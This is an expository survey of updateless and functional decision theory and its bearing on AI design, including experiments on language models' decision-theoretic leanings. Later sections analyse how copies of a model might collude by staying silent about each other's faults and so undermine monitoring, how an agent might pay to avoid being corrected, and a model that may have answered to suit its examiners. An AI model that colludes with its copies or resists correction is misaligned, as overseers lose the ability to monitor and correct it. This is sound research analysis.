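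Watching the opponent isn't the only way to lose the advantage. Thinking about what the opponent will do is a rough way of simulating them, and a driver who concludes that the other will go straight has every reason to swerve. So it may seem best to commit before thinking. Suppose that swerving is worth 0, winning is worth 10 and a crash is worth −100. A driver who has barely considered the matter, and thinks the other is 95% likely to swerve, values a commitment to going straight at

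0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

If both drivers start with this belief, both commit, and each loses 100. Soto quotes Demski, who described such a contest between updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he didn't recognise this as updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so information can't harm it and it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that this follows if the agent only wants to do well as judged by its prior. But an agent that fixes its prior early keeps any mistakes in it, and Soto expected such agents to do worse on average in complicated environments. Yudkowsky's answer works best for an agent whose prior already contains a good account of how other agents think, which a new agent would have to learn.

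Soto argued that even if an agent learned everything before deciding which facts to use, that decision would still depend on what it had learned. He and Demski had built a framework from logical inductors, hoping to get the benefits of both learning and commitment, but it left open what to update on. There are many partly updateless theories between always updating and never updating, and the two researchers found no general reason to prefer one.

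*Open-minded updatelessness* was a 2023 attempt to make early commitments safer. An agent can't have considered every possibility when it fixes its prior. If it later thinks of one it had overlooked, it extends the prior to include it and works out again which policy would have been best from that extended prior. Soto thought this helped to identify sensible partial commitments but didn't remove the trade-off. A defender replied that the theory can take into account any specific reason the agent finds to expect its policy to do harm, and that if the agent finds none, stopping would be arbitrary.

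DiGiovanni, who has also written about these races, thinks people should study them before building very capable AI systems, because the builders might otherwise lock in bad commitments. Demski continued to work with updateless theories. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that follow any of several versions of UDT would keep their own properties over time. Earlier work on this question had mostly concerned agents that act on proofs, and Löb's theorem had been an obstacle.

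### Dai's list of open problems

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He listed seven that he had hoped to solve, or see others solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory:

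1. People seem to care about themselves in particular, but a UDT agent's utility function scores whole worlds and can't change with what the agent finds out about its place in them.
2. Commitment races also occur in *logical time*, where what counts is who has reasoned further, not who moves first by the clock. The obvious form of logical updatelessness is hard to make work.
3. UDT turns disagreements about how to reason when you might be any of several observers into differences in preference. It is unclear whether this is right, or where the preferences would come from.
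4. In a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, a few unidentified CDT agents do better, as a commenter had pointed out to Yudkowsky in 2009.
5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so how should they reason about logical connections between their decisions and other people's?
7. How should one define logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, and would either lead to reasonable decisions?

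As far as Dai knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of these. The last item shows that although he had long preferred conditionals, he didn't regard them as a finished alternative to counterfactuals.

He soon withdrew the criticism of MIRI because he hadn't objected when its researchers sent him drafts. He recalled that in the early days UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once, and that nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

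One commenter thought the fourth problem wasn't serious, because an agent always benefits when others believe its choice is tied to theirs and it knows otherwise, just as it benefits from being able to cheat unnoticed. Dai worried that a CDT agent in that population has a good reason not to adopt UDT, which makes it harder to call UDT an improvement.

Another commenter was more optimistic about the whole list because of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents that are unsure which probabilities to use. The commenter proposed a version for games in which each agent begins by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members still want. Three identical agents of this kind all cooperate in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it can defect while they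 cooperate, and if all three move at very different speeds, they may all defect. The commenter first claimed that the outcome would always be efficient, but corrected this during the discussion. Dai remained sceptical because, in his experience, an approach that seems close to solving a philosophical problem usually runs into a series of new problems.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Dai's third problem matters especially for EDT, because an EDT agent that updates on being one of several copies makes bad choices. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post from early 2026, calls this double counting. The standard example is *Sleeping Beauty*. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Suppose they offer her a bet each time she wakes that pays $1 on tails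 and costs $3 on heads.

With the self-indication assumption, Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3, because she wakes twice on tails and once on heads. As an EDT agent, she also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every waking. On tails she therefore expects to win twice:

2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33

So she accepts. Before the experiment, the same policy was worth

1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50

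Beauty has counted the second waking twice, in the probability of tails and in the winnings. She would accept odds of up to 4:1, a loss of $4 on heads against a win of $1 per waking on tails, when she should accept at most 2:1. A CDT agent that updates the same way counts the second waking only in the probability, so it values the bet at 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −$0.33 and refuses.

The same error can occur without memory loss, for example when a hundred copies of an EDT agent each have their own instrument for testing a claim that is 50% likely to be true. If the claim is true, 99 of the instruments show "true", and if it is false, one does. A copy that sees "true" becomes 99% confident. It also expects 98 other copies to make the same bet if the claim is true and none if it is false, so it accepts odds of up to 99 × 99, or 9,801:1, when it should accept at most 99:1.

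The proposed solution is never to update on observations. If Beauty leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, she still bets at the correct odds of 2:1, because a bet on tails wins twice. Similarly, the copy with the instrument stays 50% confident but accepts odds of 99:1, because it is betting on behalf of 99 copies in one case and one in the other. Without changing its probabilities, it bets like an ordinary agent that learned from the instrument.

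*Operationalizing FDT* adopts this solution with reservations. An agent that learned nothing from its own reasoning couldn't think at all, so the rule allows some updating on logical arguments. But a calculator's display counts as an observation, so the agent may update on a sum it does in its head but not on the same sum done by a calculator. The post calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly". One reader saw less of a problem, arguing that probabilities are only a rough way to summarise such cases and that an agent can decline to update.

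FDT has the same double-counting problem as EDT, because it also credits one decision with the acts of many copies. This gives supporters of either theory a reason to be updateless, but no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

### Cutting links and forgetting facts

*Operationalizing FDT* also tries to specify what an FDT agent does when it sets the output of its own algorithm. In ordinary CDT, Pearl's surgery has two equivalent descriptions. In both, the agent cuts the links leading into its act and then supposes that it performs the act, but in the second it first forgets everything downstream of the act. The two are equivalent because everything downstream is still in the future, so the agent has nothing to forget.

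They come apart when the graph includes logical facts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, being in town is downstream of the fact that your algorithm pays, and you can already see that you are in town. The post values being rescued at 1,000 and paying at −1. If you forget that you are in town, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 0. If you remember, refusing is better by 1. An agent might also forget what lies downstream without cutting any links, so there are four possible rules:

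| Cuts the links into its act? | Forgets what lies downstream? | Pays the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No (this is EDT) | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |

Agents that forget being in town don't need a commitment in order to pay, but an agent that remembers could still pay if it had committed to doing so earlier, or if it chose as though it had.

The post distinguishes the two rules that pay by using *logical XOR blackmail*, a variant of XOR blackmail in which a proof replaces the blackmailer's letter. Early in life, before you have heard of updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't logically upstream of your death. An agent that cuts the links and forgets keeps its $10, because it treats its death as independent of what it does. An agent that only forgets burns the $10, because it still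 takes burning the money as evidence that it will live. According to the post, this agent should also be more likely to practise evidential cooperation with distant strangers.

An agent following either rule refuses to pay in the mugging with a digit of pi, for the same reason that a TDT agent refuses in the original mugging. The agent would pay only if logical updatelessness were added separately, and the post acknowledges that needing this addition makes its version of FDT less attractive.

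### What makes one logical fact cause another

The rules require a graph of which logical facts depend on which. *Operationalizing FDT* starts from the intuition that such dependence has a direction. The fact that your algorithm takes one box causes Omega to fill the other, and the reverse isn't true. Statisticians can often recover the direction of ordinary causes from *conditional independence*, the pattern of which facts stop being informative about each other once you know a third. The post suggests defining logical causes in the same way, and considers three sources for the pattern:

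- **The agent's own uncertainty.** An agent that hasn't worked out the facts has probabilities for them, and these show which facts are independent. But if the agent already knows the facts, every probability is close to 0 or 1 and the pattern disappears. It would have to return to an earlier state of belief or erase some of its arguments.
- **A logical inductor.** The inductor's prices from an earlier day could supply the missing state of ignorance.
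- **Shared structure in proofs.** Two facts are related if a proof of one helps you write a proof of the other, so that the shortest proof of both is shorter than the two separate proofs together. Since people become confident of many things without proof, the post would extend this to less rigorous arguments.

The last one works even for an agent that already knows the facts. But a commenter pointed out that it can detect only one kind of dependence, because a proof of one fact can't make another fact harder to prove, whereas ordinary evidence can make a claim less likely. The post doesn't show that the resulting graphs would match anyone's intuitions about what causes what.

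Another difficulty applies to all three. Different causal graphs can imply exactly the same pattern of independence but different outcomes if the agent had acted otherwise. The post argues that real graphs contain so many facts that some other pattern will probably rule out the wrong graphs.

In practice, the post recommends starting with an intuitive guess at the graph and revising it until it fits the independence pattern. This goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares did in 2017, when they took the graph as given, because evidence can now count against a graph. But the first guess still comes from the person analysing the problem, and the post acknowledges that a proper theory would not need it. The agent also has to forget a logical fact while remembering how that fact relates to others, which raises Soto's question about what exactly to remove.

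### The best-of-three button

Since EDT and FDT both have to give up ordinary updating, *Operationalizing FDT* asks why one shouldn't go back to CDT. Besides Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between copies, it describes a case in which you are deterministic and someone simulates you three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. Every press costs you $1, and you get $1,000 if at least two copies press.

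All three copies will do the same thing, so the only possible totals are $997 and $0. A CDT agent treats the other two copies' choices as fixed. If both press, the prize is won without its press, and if neither does, one press isn't enough. The agent knows the other two can't differ from each other, so it concludes that pressing would only waste $1, and it doesn't press.

In a variant, pressing is free, but you lose $1 if exactly one copy presses. That can't happen to a deterministic agent, but the CDT agent imagines being the only one to press, so it doesn't press. The post concedes that FDT also reasons about impossible situations, but argues that this one is much less reasonable than the ones FDT considers.

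Some readers replied that CDT does better if the copies can randomise. Taylor's theorem about memoryless agents implies that CDT with the self-indication assumption permits the best policy, which here is to press with a probability of about 99.95%. The chance that the other two copies disagree is then just large enough to make pressing worth the $1 it costs. CDT equally permits never pressing. The failure therefore depends heavily on certainty that the copies will match, but this reply doesn't help an agent that can't randomise.

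The post remained "very uncertain" about whether to trust evidential or logical-causal intuitions. Logical XOR blackmail doesn't settle the matter, because it allows several responses. You might burn the $10 because doing so is good evidence that you will live, or keep it because burning it doesn't cause you to live. You might also keep it because you would have committed to doing so before you found the proof. Or you might reject the example, because an agent that never updates on observations can't learn from a trustworthy messenger that it must either die or burn the money. It is also hard to see how the agent could prove this if dying and burning the money were logically unconnected.

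The post's standard is that a theory should give the right answer for the right reason. One commenter objected that its appendix mostly judges theories by whether their answers seem right, when the question should be what it means for a decision to have good consequences. The same objection applies to much of the debate since Newcomb's problem was introduced.

### Commitment instead of rationality

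In July 2026 Elias Schmied published two posts about why these arguments so rarely persuade outsiders. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* starts from the view, which almost everyone accepts, that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse blackmail if you can. Schmied proposes a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps it pays Parfit's driver and even takes the box with the bomb in MacAskill's example, and so burns to death. Schmied leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory, and uses *commitment theory* for the study of when to bind your later self to act irrationally. A critic could then accept FDT's advice about what kind of agent to become without having to call taking the box with the bomb rational.

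Dai objected in the comments on the LessWrong version that this gives up the more important argument. He wanted to know what rationality is, and didn't want to concede that people should make themselves irrational until he had ruled out a theory on which they simply do what is rational. Schmied answered that he meant the idea to start a conversation and didn't think it worked in the end. Another commenter thought supporters of EDT had a stronger reason to be updateless than commitment, since EDT with updating double counts.

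Yudkowsky rejected the equivalence with FDT. A CDT agent that makes a grand commitment becomes what he calls "son-of-CDT", which he argued loses every race to commit. As in the retro blackmail case, a CDT agent has no reason to extend its commitments to predictions based on its old code. Schmied replied that nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for this to matter. That may be true of people, but it isn't true of a program whose original code someone has kept.

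The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about the rational act and FDT about the rational decision algorithm. He took Newcomb's problem to show that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, and compared this to the difference between judging individual acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. Yudkowsky answered that an FDT agent treats its algorithm as fixed and asks what the output should be, rather than choosing among algorithms. Schmied also disagreed, because FDT's supporters claim that refusing the blackmailer is the correct act, even for someone who had made no prior commitment.

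### Does the theory need a metaphysics?

Schmied's other post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, is about that person. Suppose a blackmailer threatens an AI the moment someone switches it on, before it can commit to anything. Refusing will now simply cost it more than paying. Schmied sees three ways to justify a refusal:

- There are other branches of reality, and by refusing, the AI makes it the case that it escapes blackmail in them.
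- There is one reality, and refusing makes it impossible that the blackmail ever happened.
- The AI may be the abstract computation itself, which determines whether any blackmail takes place in the physical world.

All three are claims about what exists, and Schmied accuses FDT's supporters of relying on them without admitting it. He thinks something like them is true. According to his summary in *Decision theory and metaphysics*, another post defends the metaphysics that FDT needs.

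Several commenters denied that updatelessness needs a metaphysics. They argued that an agent can compare strategies in a model without believing that everything in the model exists, just as people use probabilities without believing in parallel worlds, and that CDT agents in a deterministic universe also consider acts they will never perform. One commenter added that nobody expects a metaphysics from a poker player who rolls a die to decide whether to fold, and then folds a hand that was worth playing. Schmied answered that the poker player could have committed to the strategy beforehand, and that ordinary decision theories never require an agent to imagine making its own present situation impossible.

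The commenters are right that an agent can carry out FDT's calculation without any such beliefs. But that doesn't explain why the result should matter to the blackmailed AI. Schmied at least tries to explain this with the three answers.

The claim that an agent is its algorithm has met similar doubts. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni questioned whether it motivates logical updatelessness, and a reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper already contained the argument. Schmied complains that the paper never presents the idea as a metaphysical claim.

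Dai pointed out that his first post on UDT had explicitly suggested that all mathematical structures might physically exist. If every possible world exists, it makes sense to keep considering the ones you don't observe. But Dai couldn't see how to extend this reasoning to logical updatelessness, because it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too.

Schmied suggested treating a calculation as one more experience that could be mistaken. When Omega tells you that a digit of pi is even, you might be a version of yourself that has miscalculated, in a world where the digit is odd. Another commenter replied with Soto's objection that nobody has a rule for which of the agent's thoughts to make false. Schmied thought that some part of the agent's reasoning must be calculating the digit, so the difficulty was technical, not metaphysical. He later withdrew some of his wording.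 Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same about logical counterfactuals in 2017, but nobody had yet found the technical solution.

The discussion also shows some participants' views as of the summer of 2026. Dai said that progress had stalled and that he knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT. He thought FDT was more prominent mainly because it had been published as an academic paper and because Yudkowsky preferred logical counterfactuals to logical conditionals. Schmied preferred an updateless form of EDT, but he no longer thought the choice between EDT and CDT especially important, citing Demski's argument that the two coincide.

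## What the dispute left undecided for AI design

Researchers gave different accounts of how these theories would help anyone build a safe AI system. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers should know what a good decision is before they build a system that makes important ones. In their example, an evolutionary algorithm was meant to produce an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A system more capable than people could surprise its designers in many more ways, so they would need to understand why its way of making decisions works, even in situations they never tested.

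Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of an ideal decision procedure so that designers would know what their practical methods were supposed to approximate. They didn't expect anyone to run the ideal procedure. If defining it proved too hard, designers could ask the AI to work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think, but they would first have to trust its judgement on that question.

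Bensinger later said that the research had always been mainly an attempt to understand how decisions work, rather than to stop somebody from building CDT into an AI by mistake. CDT and EDT both recommend strange behaviour in some cases, which suggested to him that people misunderstand something basic about decisions. He hoped that clearing this up would answer many questions about optimization in general. He didn't mind if correct reasoning arose in an AI without anyone specifying it, as long as the system was safe and people could still check the properties that made it safe.

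Schmied doubts that anyone will program a decision theory into a very capable system. He expects such systems to reason informally and within limits, as people do, only much better. A commenter replied that an AI with unchallenged power would need a nearly optimal theory from the start, because nobody could correct it afterwards. So far, language models fit Schmied's expectation better, since their developers don't give them a formula for expected utility. But a model can learn a way of making decisions that its developers never specified.

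In late 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. This change in priorities did not resolve the problem of logical counterfactuals. Demski and others kept publishing, but much of the newer work on these design questions has come from Google, universities and AI companies.

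### What training rewards

Developers train a language model on text and then reinforce the outputs that score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions an argument by Alex Mallen that this second stage may favour CDT. Many reinforcement learning algorithms select the acts that cause a high reward, which is also what CDT recommends.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a direct test on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold the usual price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, each gains nothing. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1.

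The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by what it would earn, on average, against the other 15. Suppose that eight answers cooperate and eight defect:

Cooperate: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

The average score is 0.5, so training makes the cooperating answers less likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. This happens whenever the group is split, even though a group's average score is the share of its members that cooperate. The scoring rule works like CDT because it scores each answer against the others while holding those others fixed. Rewarding whole groups for their average score would have reinforced cooperation.

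After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. It never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational before training, and agreed in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. The trained model's answers therefore depended heavily on the wording of the question.

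The experimenters designed the setup to make the effect easy to produce, and they claimed only that it is possible. They thought developers were very unlikely to train a commercial model on such dilemmas, though more general training with several agents might have a similar, perhaps much weaker, effect. Developers might also easily cancel the effect by training for the attitudes they want.

The person or program that scores an answer also needs a way to judge its worth. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), Oesterheld asked how to implement a given decision theory in an AI, and studied agents that seek an overseer's approval. What such an agent does can depend on both the decision theory it uses to seek approval and the one the overseer uses to judge its actions.

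### Asking language models about Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model understands the theories, such as by asking what CDT would recommend. These questions have correct answers, which a second expert checked, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box.

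Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with a better understanding of the theories also agreed more often with EDT. To test whether all models lean towards EDT and the abler ones are just better at working out what it recommends, the researchers compared questions about the same scenario. A model's overall understanding still helped predict its choice after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario.

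In June 2026, Anthropic reported the same pattern in its recent models. Understanding and agreement with EDT also both increased when a model spent more computation on its answer. But the attitude questions were written to distinguish EDT from CDT, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of them. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly considered FDT or a related theory:

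| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | The FDT and EDT answer every time |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | The FDT answer 10 times |

Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards FDT. The second row is the better evidence for this, but it covers only 12 cases, and Anthropic had no expert labels to check whether the model was right about what FDT recommends.

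One of the 12 was XOR blackmail, with the $100 million demand from Soares and Fallenstein's paper. Mythos 5 refused to pay, reasoning that paying would only be "managing the news". It also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and wrote "The expected answer: No". It may have been giving the answer it thought the examiner wanted, and Anthropic says awareness of being tested may have contributed. An updateless EDT agent would also refuse, so the case can't show whether a model reasons by conditionals or by logical counterfactuals.

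When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly which decision theory is correct, each chose FDT in all 100 samples. Both models were probably trained on a lot of text from LessWrong or influenced by it, so their agreement is weak evidence that FDT is right. It also may not predict how they would act toward a copy of themselves when something is at stake.

Anthropic now also includes the questions on understanding in an index of *conceptual reasoning*, the ability to think well about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can easily settle. Soares and Fallenstein's fallback plan would require an AI with this ability. However, a model can get full marks on the questions on understanding by knowing what every theory recommends, even if it can't tell which theory is best.

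### Copies that check each other's work

Anthropic tests these attitudes because they may affect how future models treat their copies. A model that leans towards EDT may cooperate with copies it has never communicated with. This may make it easier for other agents to work with the model, but harder for developers to use one copy to monitor another.

Suppose two copies of a model review each other's code, and each has left a fault in its own. A copy gains 1 for reporting the other's fault and loses 3 if the other reports its fault. A CDT agent reports, since this gains 1 whatever the other copy does. An EDT agent expects the other copy to act as it does, so it compares 1 − 3 = −2 for reporting with 0 for silence, and stays silent. An FDT agent also stays silent. But a copy that only wanted people to find the faults would report under any of these theories. The choice of decision theory therefore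 matters most when developers have failed to give the model the aims they intended, which is also when they most need the copies to monitor each other.

A developer could respond by training monitors towards CDT and other models towards a theory that supports cooperation. Nobody has shown that the difference would last, particularly when both are trained from the same model.

Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a published constitution, which addresses these questions through guidance on behaviour. In it, Anthropic notes that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, encourages Claude to think of a reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and asks Claude not to collude with its copies in unsafe behaviour. Thinking in policies resembles updateless reasoning, but such reasoning might recommend the kind of collusion that the constitution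 forbids. In its discussion of the decision theory tests, Anthropic doesn't say which theory it wants its models to follow.

A system may also face a prisoner's dilemma with the people who built it, who know its workings unusually well. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether the system will cooperate. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the system to, and the payoffs are the same as before, with 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. By an evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the system and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, but a CDT agent still defects. Developers who want a system to keep its bargains with them therefore have a reason to avoid CDT, even though they might prefer it in a monitor.

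### Threats and large demands

An agent that chooses its policy in advance can deter a blackmailer who studies it before making a threat, but it can do much worse against someone who asks for a lot. In a game Slepnev described, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing.

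One player is a person and the other is a proof-based UDT agent that can fully simulate the person. The person knows little about UDT except that it predicts people well, and so expects the agent to predict a 9 and write 1. The person writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that an agent could lose by being the better predictor.

A developer could build the agent to insist on at least 5. Someone who knew this would ask for no more than 5, but someone who didn't might still write 9, and then both would get nothing. A rule against paying blackmailers wouldn't help either, because someone who writes 9 hasn't threatened anyone. If both sides use fixed demands, they can end up in a commitment race. The theories don't determine how much an agent should insist on, or how much it should risk to get it.

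### Changing one's own decision theory

If a capable system could repair its own way of choosing, designers might not need to get it right. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the system would judge any repair by the theory it already has. Their example has four steps:

1. A CDT agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play a prisoner's dilemma.

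At step 1 the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't do this at step 1, it won't at step 3 either, because it then treats the other copy's decision as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same at both steps, but its counterfactuals have changed. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its counterfactuals its *optimization target*.

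A CDT agent would want to stop this target from changing, so it would rewrite itself to follow, from then on, whatever plan is best by the causal counterfactuals at the time of the rewrite. Yudkowsky later criticised the resulting agent, called "son-of-CDT". It does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it, such as retro blackmail.

The agent may even pay to avoid a repair. Suppose it expects a retro blackmailer to release the virus whatever it does now. Being able to give in to the blackmailer would save it $50 million, so by its own calculation it should be willing to pay $49 million to stop anyone from patching it to always refuse. Developers who plan to correct a system's decision theory later therefore can't assume that it will accept the correction, though they can still retrain a language model without its agreement as long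 as it can't interfere. Soares and Fallenstein thought EDT was unstable for similar reasons.

Researchers say a design *tiles* if the successors it builds keep its important properties. Eisenstat had a tiling theorem, but it required the agent to get feedback on its counterfactuals and, according to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, excluded Newcomb-like problems. Demski expected agents that follow permissive CDT to tile badly when such problems are possible. He hoped restrictive CDT would do better, but he had no proof.

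### Feedback on acts not taken

An agent on its own never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently, but Demski suggested that a person could tell it. In his repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, the market keeps predicting $11 for two-boxing, which the agent doesn't choose, and a person could correct that prediction to $1.

People can't comment on every alternative to every decision, so Demski wanted them to concentrate on the estimates that looked most wrong. He knew people aren't good at giving numerical rewards, and thought they would be even worse at judging the value of the whole future that follows an act. They might instead set limits, for example by pointing out that an act can't be worth more than a certain amount because it would destroy something valuable. Approval is easier to give, but an agent that only seeks approval makes less use of its own decision theory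 and model of the world. The proposal assumes that the agent hasn't manipulated the people giving it feedback.

Demski was particularly interested in modelling the person as a logical inductor. In that model, the person's early judgements could be badly wrong, as long as they improved with thought, and the person wouldn't need a fixed utility function that anyone could write down.

None of this settles which counterfactuals are correct. A person who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would tell the agent that $11 had been right. The agent can pick up the person's decision theory from such feedback, as with Oesterheld's overseer, so developers would still have to choose whom to ask.

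### Guarantees about what an agent earns

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that mostly avoids questions about single acts. Each hypothesis allows a range of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by how well it does under the worst of them. Researchers try to prove that the agent's reward approaches what it could have gotten if it had known the right hypothesis from the start.

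Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, described a simple case in the comments on Demski's post. Time is divided into episodes, and nothing carries over from one to the next. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses. It acts on one at a time, sees what it earns, and gradually favours those that earn the most. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends one box earns $10 an episode and a hypothesis that recommends both earns $1. The agent learns to take one box without ever estimating what the other choice would have earned in the same episode.

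Kosoy also pointed out that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express joint beliefs about observations and actions, as in EDT. When she asked for a case in which an agent using such hypotheses would fail because it doesn't treat proofs as certain, Demski had none to offer.

A guarantee of this kind requires assuming there are no *traps*, meaning acts that do permanent damage, such as pressing the button that destroys the world. Someone who knows where the traps are could warn the agent, so human feedback might help here too. But many of the decisions that matter most for safety can't be repeated, and the agent still has to judge those acts before anyone has tried them.

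### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach lets the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. It builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a standard for general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a broad class of programs could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans accordingly. AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world, as Alexei does when he plays his video game.

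Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. This agent looks for programs that explain its acts as well as what it perceives. The two agents weigh a hypothesis differently:

AIXI: prior weight × P(percepts | acts)

Joint AIXI: prior weight × P(percepts and acts)

The second formula includes the act under consideration, so that act counts as evidence about the world, and joint AIXI behaves like a version of EDT.

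Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept just repeats the agent's last act. Ordinary AIXI does learn this environment. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's confidence that the next percept will match its last act never converges to certainty. No computer program could generate these sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one itself. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case because the agent's acts are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe.

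Joint AIXI allows for the possibility that the sequence stops, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 is a small change that removes much of the problem, because Joint AIXI then learns every deterministic environment. Researchers don't yet know whether this also works when the environment is partly random.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another way of combining hypotheses that seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, but it adjusts these weights by CDT's standards as evidence comes in. Similarly, the scoring rule in Kimi's training had already settled what counted as success. An agent meant to learn its decision theory from experience still needs a way to score the candidates, and the scoring can favour one of them.

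To avoid the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses, MIRI researchers had earlier given AIXI a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. The agent's own behaviour is then among the things it can predict. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but such an agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about systems that improve themselves.

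*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) used reflective oracles to build agents that predict one another. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent can learn that others resemble it. It then treats its own choice as evidence about theirs, as EDT recommends, and cooperates with an exact copy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Unlike FairBot, it doesn't need to read the other player's code.

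For example, suppose the agent gives probability q to the other player being its copy, and otherwise expects a stranger who cooperates half the time. If its choice doesn't change q, then with the same payoffs as before:

Cooperate: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q

Defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

It cooperates if q is more than one half.

The agent also has a general reason to expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse the shared part. An agent that favours simple hypotheses therefore starts out believing that its own policy carries some information about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for the prior they use, and see it as support for EDT-like reasoning in embedded agents. They also point out that language models, like their agents, predict both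 their inputs and their outputs. But developers usually then train these models with reinforcement learning, which can move them away from EDT-like reasoning, as it did with Kimi.

The predictions become accurate if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. When several such agents interact, Meulemans and colleagues prove that they approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. These beliefs can still be wrong about acts that nobody takes. Two copies might both defect because each believes the other would defect even if it cooperated itself. Both would predict the game perfectly, so neither would see evidence of its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true similarities between the agents, but their convergence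 theorem covers only the subjective kind.
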